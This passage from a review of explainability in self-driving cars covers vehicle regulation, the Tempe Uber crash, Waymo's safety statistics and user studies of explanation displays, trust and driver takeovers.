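The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds little to this directly. Section B of Annex I lists the EU's vehicle approval laws, and Article 2 exempts AI in products covered by those laws from most of the Act, including the duties to keep logs and to make outputs interpretable to users. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies to certain decisions about people, in areas such as hiring and credit, and not to a car's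 braking.

The duties differ in what they would have given investigators after the Tempe crash:

| Duty | Where it appears | What it would have provided |
|---|---|---|
| Record events | UN Regulation 157 | The system was on until the operator took the wheel |
| Record images | Draft UN regulation | Herzberg visible for about the last 2 seconds |
| Document a safety argument | UL 4600, new UN rules | Uber's reasons for considering its tests safe |
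| Explain a particular output | No general duty in these rules | Why the car predicted that she would not cross |

The investigators could work out the last row only because Uber's software happened to produce readable classes and paths, and Uber gave them the data and replayed it for them. A company with an end-to-end model could fully meet the first three duties and still be unable to answer the fourth question. The rules may become more specific about AI, since a UN working group plans to submit a reference document on AI in vehicles in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

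### What fixed interfaces throw away

A drawback of readable interfaces is that they can omit information the planner needs. A list of objects typically gives each person a position, a speed and a class, but it may leave out that a woman at the kerb is looking at her phone or that a police officer is waving. A planner that receives only the list can't react to these details, even if the cameras capture them. An end-to-end network can learn to use them without anyone specifying them in advance.

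The Tempe crash also supports this objection. The object classes that made the log readable helped cause the crash, because the software discarded an object's track when its class changed. A system that followed the moving shape without classifying it could have predicted that it would enter the car's lane. Uber's new software kept the classes but stopped discarding the track, which suggests that the fault lay in this rule rather than in having classes. Designers still have to foresee such interactions, and each readable interface adds more of them.

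Engineers can preserve information that the list of objects leaves out by passing learned features to the planner alongside the list, but correcting an object in a replay may then have no effect on the planner's output. For a driving company, the choice depends on whether the additional information prevents more crashes than the loss of traceability causes. No study in this field has measured that directly.

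### Arguing from crash statistics

Developers can also use outcomes to argue that their cars are safe, without explaining any decision. Over 271.3 million miles without a driver up to June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo's cars were in 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars were in three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

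Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found similar results. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Crashes serious enough to report to the police were 68 per cent less frequent overall. The reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers but the sample was small.

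This is better evidence of safety than any explanation method has produced. A regulator forced to choose should prefer a car with this record to a fully readable car with no record.

The comparison has known gaps. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the IIHS study includes no freeway driving, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer occupants can be hurt. The empty cars cannot explain most of the benefit, because Waymo's cars also had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's own figures also leave out freeways, and the cities where it operates have little snow.

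The figures also cover only one company. Other companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The IIHS researchers had to review 736 crash reports and judge which crashes a person would have reported to the police. They consider the present system too poor to monitor a larger fleet continuously.

New software is harder to assess because earlier versions drove the recorded miles. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles. A new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that it does better. To show that it also beats Waymo's own record of three such crashes, it would need about 270 million miles without one, which is as far as all earlier versions together have driven. Counting less serious crashes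 gives an answer sooner, but they may have different causes.

Before each release, Waymo uses a safety case and other internal checks to decide whether the new version is safe enough. It uses crash data afterwards to confirm that this process works, but does not claim that these statistics settle whether a version is safe enough. Evidence about individual parts is most valuable before release, when the new version has no record on the road.

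Rare events are the other weak point, as Uber's record before the Tempe crash shows. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents with Uber's cars in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Uber's cars had driven the 11-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, a total of about 560,000 miles. Waymo puts the rate of serious-injury crashes for human drivers in Phoenix at 0.10 per million miles, which works out to about 0.06 crashes over that distance. Ordinary drivers would almost certainly have had no serious-injury crashes on the route, so the same record for Uber's cars was very weak evidence that the software was safe. A test with a pedestrian whom the software kept reclassifying could have revealed the fault in an afternoon.

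## Whether explanations help drivers, passengers and engineers

A software monitor can use a readable output such as "yield" without anyone reading it, but researchers have to test the output with people to find out whether it helps them. The answer depends on what the researchers measure and how much time the person has.

### What researchers measure

| Measure | Typical method | Main weakness |
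|---|---|---|
| Trust | Ratings after a drive or a video | High trust is harmful when the car is wrong |
| Understanding | Questions about what the car detected and why it acted | People may just repeat what the display showed |
| Prediction | Participants say what the car will do next | Answers given at leisure may differ from judgements made while driving |
| Takeover | Time until the driver steers or brakes, and the quality of the driving afterwards | Requires dangerous situations, so most tests use simulators |
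| Fault finding | Share of participants who find a known fault | Requires participants with time and skill |

A driver can take over quickly but badly, for example by swerving into the next lane. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) therefore assesses reaction time, objective takeover quality and the driver's own rating separately.

Trust is easy to measure, but a higher trust rating does not always mean a safer driver. Suppose a car makes 100 decisions and 5 of them are wrong. A driver who accepts all 100 would probably report more trust than one who overrides the 5 wrong ones, but the second driver is safer. Accepting a system's wrong outputs is called overreliance, and researchers cannot detect it from trust ratings unless they also know when the system was wrong.

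### More trust in a failing car

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 drivers in a motion simulator. The simulated car was partly automated, so the driver had to supervise it at all times. It failed six times per drive without warning, for example when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle.

Twelve drivers had no display. The others saw, projected onto the view ahead, coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a green line for its planned path, or both. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the green line ran into the hazard, or both, so an attentive driver could notice the problem.

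The green line raised trust by 15.5 points, on a scale where the average rating was 46, and the line and boxes together raised it by 20.8. Drivers gave these ratings right after the car had been about to hit something, so the extra trust was misplaced. The boxes alone did not significantly raise trust, but they raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

No display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Wang and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect, in which the displays raised awareness and drivers who reported more awareness took over more often. For the green line, however, the estimated direct effect (−0.34) cancels out the indirect one (+0.33). Drivers also rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had caught the failure, which may have influenced their ratings.

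The study was too small to rule out a benefit from the displays, since it had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Its discussion also describes higher awareness at night, although its results show lower awareness.

On average, drivers took over only 1.1 seconds before the end of the event, although the first clue to the hazard had been visible for at least 8 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 15 metres in 1.1 seconds, which is barely enough for an emergency stop. The study counted any clear movement of the steering wheel or brake pedal as a successful takeover, so some of these takeovers might still have ended in a crash.

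### The explanations people like and the ones that work

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, compared four ways of explaining how the same simulated car drove on a three-lane motorway. The car followed the rules of a three-level decision tree. Each of 231 online participants saw these rules as a tree, a paragraph, simplified and indented text, or a short computer program.

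Participants watched four eight-second clips and predicted what the car would do next, first without the explanation and then with it. They also rated their confidence. The score rewards people for being confident when right and penalises them for being confident when wrong:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{after}}\,\delta_i^{\text{after}} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{before}}\,\delta_i^{\text{before}}$$

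Here $\delta_i$ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $c_i$ is the confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who goes from a wrong answer with confidence 0.4 to a right one with confidence 0.8 gains 1.2 points on that question.

Participants who saw the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than those who saw the simplified text, and their scores were 2.5 points higher. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful. Trust did not differ significantly between the formats, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the tree's advantage.

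The text did relatively better among people with little computing experience, which suggests that engineers would benefit more from a tree than passengers would. All four formats described the car's rules completely and correctly, which nobody can do for a large driving network, so the experiment shows only how much the format matters when the explanation is perfect.

Drivers' preferences are also a poor guide to which explanations help them. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator study by Koo and colleagues in which drivers preferred messages that gave only the reason for the car's action, but drove more safely when the messages gave both the action and the reason. In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Manhua Wang reports a simulator study with 39 participants, which found that drivers preferred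 more information but that it might slow their response to hazards.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether more information makes driving safer. The answer probably depends on when the message arrives. At 100 km/h, a car travels 56 metres while the driver looks at a display for two seconds. Those two seconds hardly matter on an empty road, but they could be all the time the driver has to react when a hazard appears. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) therefore recommends alerting drivers at particular moments, such as when conditions change substantially or a sensor fails, instead of explaining continuously.

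### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car that always drove correctly. Participants saw each scene three times, in random order, each time with a different explanation. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the correct version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". The second version had a cyclist instead of a pedestrian, and the third also had the car merging right.

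| Average response | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Would rather rely on the car than drive (%) | 36.5 | 24.3 | 16.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Kaufman and colleagues call the last row surprising because the driving was identical. But the result makes sense if participants took the explanation as evidence of what the car had detected, since a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make a more serious mistake later. This inference is sound only if the explanation is faithful, and if it isn't, people may lose confidence in a car that drives well.

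Displays can also make people think better of the driving. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, showed 238 people the same recording of a human-driven car, with or without the predicted paths of other vehicles. Those who saw the predictions rated the car's steering 5.9 out of 7, and those who did not rated it 5.5.

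The evidence on whether explanations reduce overreliance is mixed. Kaufman and colleagues cite one study in which explanations reduced it and another in which they increased it. They also cite work by Cabitza and colleagues, who found that non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. These results may differ partly because people can check some explanations but not others. A passenger watching the road can see that the car has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist, but cannot check a claim that the car estimated a 12 per cent chance of another vehicle cutting in.

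### Who has seen behaviour modes

Several studies have shown behaviour modes to people acting as passengers. For *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* (2022), Colley, Rädler and colleagues recruited 216 people online to watch a drive through a busy city centre. In half of the versions, coloured circles above pedestrians showed whether they were predicted to cross, predicted to stay on the pavement or too uncertain to predict. Arrows showed the predicted paths of other vehicles.

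These predictions raised mental workload from 9.9 to 12.4 on a 20-point scale, and participants found the view more cluttered. They also lowered people's belief that the car recognised every pedestrian, from 5.7 to 4.5 out of 7. The drop could be an improvement, because the circles came from a real neural network and made its uncertainty visible, but the ratings alone do not show which group's belief was more accurate.

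The same research group got opposite results for the car's own planned path. Showing the path lowered trust from 3.5 to 3.1 out of 5 in the 2022 study but raised it from 3.4 to 3.7 in the 2023 study. The 2022 video showed a busy city centre, with a path the researchers had drawn by hand. The 2023 video showed a calmer town, with a path computed by a real planner. Either difference could explain the change, so neither result supports a general rule about planned paths.

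In the 2023 study, the prediction model computed six possible paths for each vehicle, but Colley and colleagues displayed only the most probable one to avoid clutter. This can hide a less likely but more dangerous behaviour, such as a cut-in. Some participants asked for discrete states like "turning" or "stopping", which would take up less space and might leave room for a second behaviour.

In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) had 50 people watch commuting videos with icons for pedestrians' intentions, twice a day for three days. Trust and perceived safety rose over the three days, although inconsistent predictions drew mixed reactions. Growing familiarity with the videos could also explain the rise.

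None of these participants had to take over from the car. The supervising drivers in the simulator study by Wang and colleagues saw detected objects and the car's own path, but not what other road users might do. The safety driver in the CW-Net trial saw named concepts, but only in a handful of planned situations on a private track. It is therefore still unknown whether a label such as "cut in" helps a driver brake sooner.

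### What passengers want to see, and when

For passengers in fully automated cars, the main benefit of an explanation is comfort. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested displays in real vehicles on the road, using mixed reality to add the graphics. It compared displays of what the car perceived, what it attended to, or both, shown either all the time or only in risky situations.

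Passengers rated usability, trust, safety and awareness higher when a display showed them what the car perceived, even though it gave no reasons. The display did not add to their mental load. Kim and colleagues also suggest using an estimate of traffic risk to decide when to show explanations, especially for passengers who feel overwhelmed by information.

Other research casts doubt on using risk to decide when to give an explanation. Jansen and colleagues describe a study by Ha and colleagues in which people preferred no explanation in high-risk scenes, while explanations that gave a cause produced the most trust in low-risk ones. The form of the explanation may matter here, since a passenger can take in a highlighted pedestrian faster than a sentence about one. Passengers also differ in when they want an explanation. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that data on body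 movement and physiological state were key to predicting when passengers want one.

### Engineers have more time but fewer studies

An engineer investigating a recorded failure may have days, so a display that would overload a driver may suit them well.

*A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) treats locating a fault, explaining how and why the failure happened, and repairing the fault as separate tasks. The study calls explanation a key step in debugging. That is a reasonable view of how engineers work, but it doesn't show how much time an explanation saves or how many more faults engineers find with one.

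The clearest measured benefit in driving comes from the counterfactual images, which helped people find a planted flaw in a classifier. In their survey on behaviour modes, Carrasco Limeros and colleagues recorded only which display experts found easier to understand. People can prefer one format but perform better with another, as the tree and text experiment showed.

Research on software debugging offers a better study design. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) reports a study in which 21 participants were given four real faults in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They received only material such as logs and outputs for two of the faults, and an automatic diagnosis as well for the other two. Some diagnoses were partly wrong, which let the researchers examine whether participants could still choose the right repair.

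A similar trial could give engineers recorded driving failures with known causes in perception, prediction or planning, and show the behaviour modes to only half of the engineers. Some of the modes should be misleading, because an engineer who trusts a wrong label could spend days repairing the wrong part.

### From videos and simulators to the road

Online studies are best at showing whether people understand an explanation, because physical danger has little effect on whether someone reads a tree or a sentence correctly. They are much weaker evidence of whether people would rely on a self-driving car. Someone who clicks "take control myself" after a 20-second video risks nothing and has been paying attention because the study required it, whereas a passenger on the way to work may be reading or asleep.

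Simulators can measure real reactions, but the drivers expect trouble. In the study by Wang and colleagues, drivers practised with a silent failure beforehand and then met six more in one session. A driver on the road might supervise a car for months before it fails, and would probably react more slowly. The study also included only drivers aged 23 to 42. A difference between two displays may still hold on the road, but reaction times measured this way are likely to be too short and success rates too high.

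Studies also differ on whether trust changes over time. Trust rose over three days of videos in the study by Jansen and colleagues, but they cite a simulator study by Large and colleagues in which trust stayed stable over five days.

*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites on-road work that confirmed the value of showing detected objects and the car's planned path. It does not mention similar confirmation for showing the predicted behaviour of other road users, which increased mental load in an earlier study. Researchers cannot let a car fail without warning in front of real pedestrians, so road studies mostly measure how people feel about a car that is working properly. A closed track with dummy pedestrians and a second set of brakes would allow a more realistic test of takeovers, though drivers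 would still know they were in an experiment.
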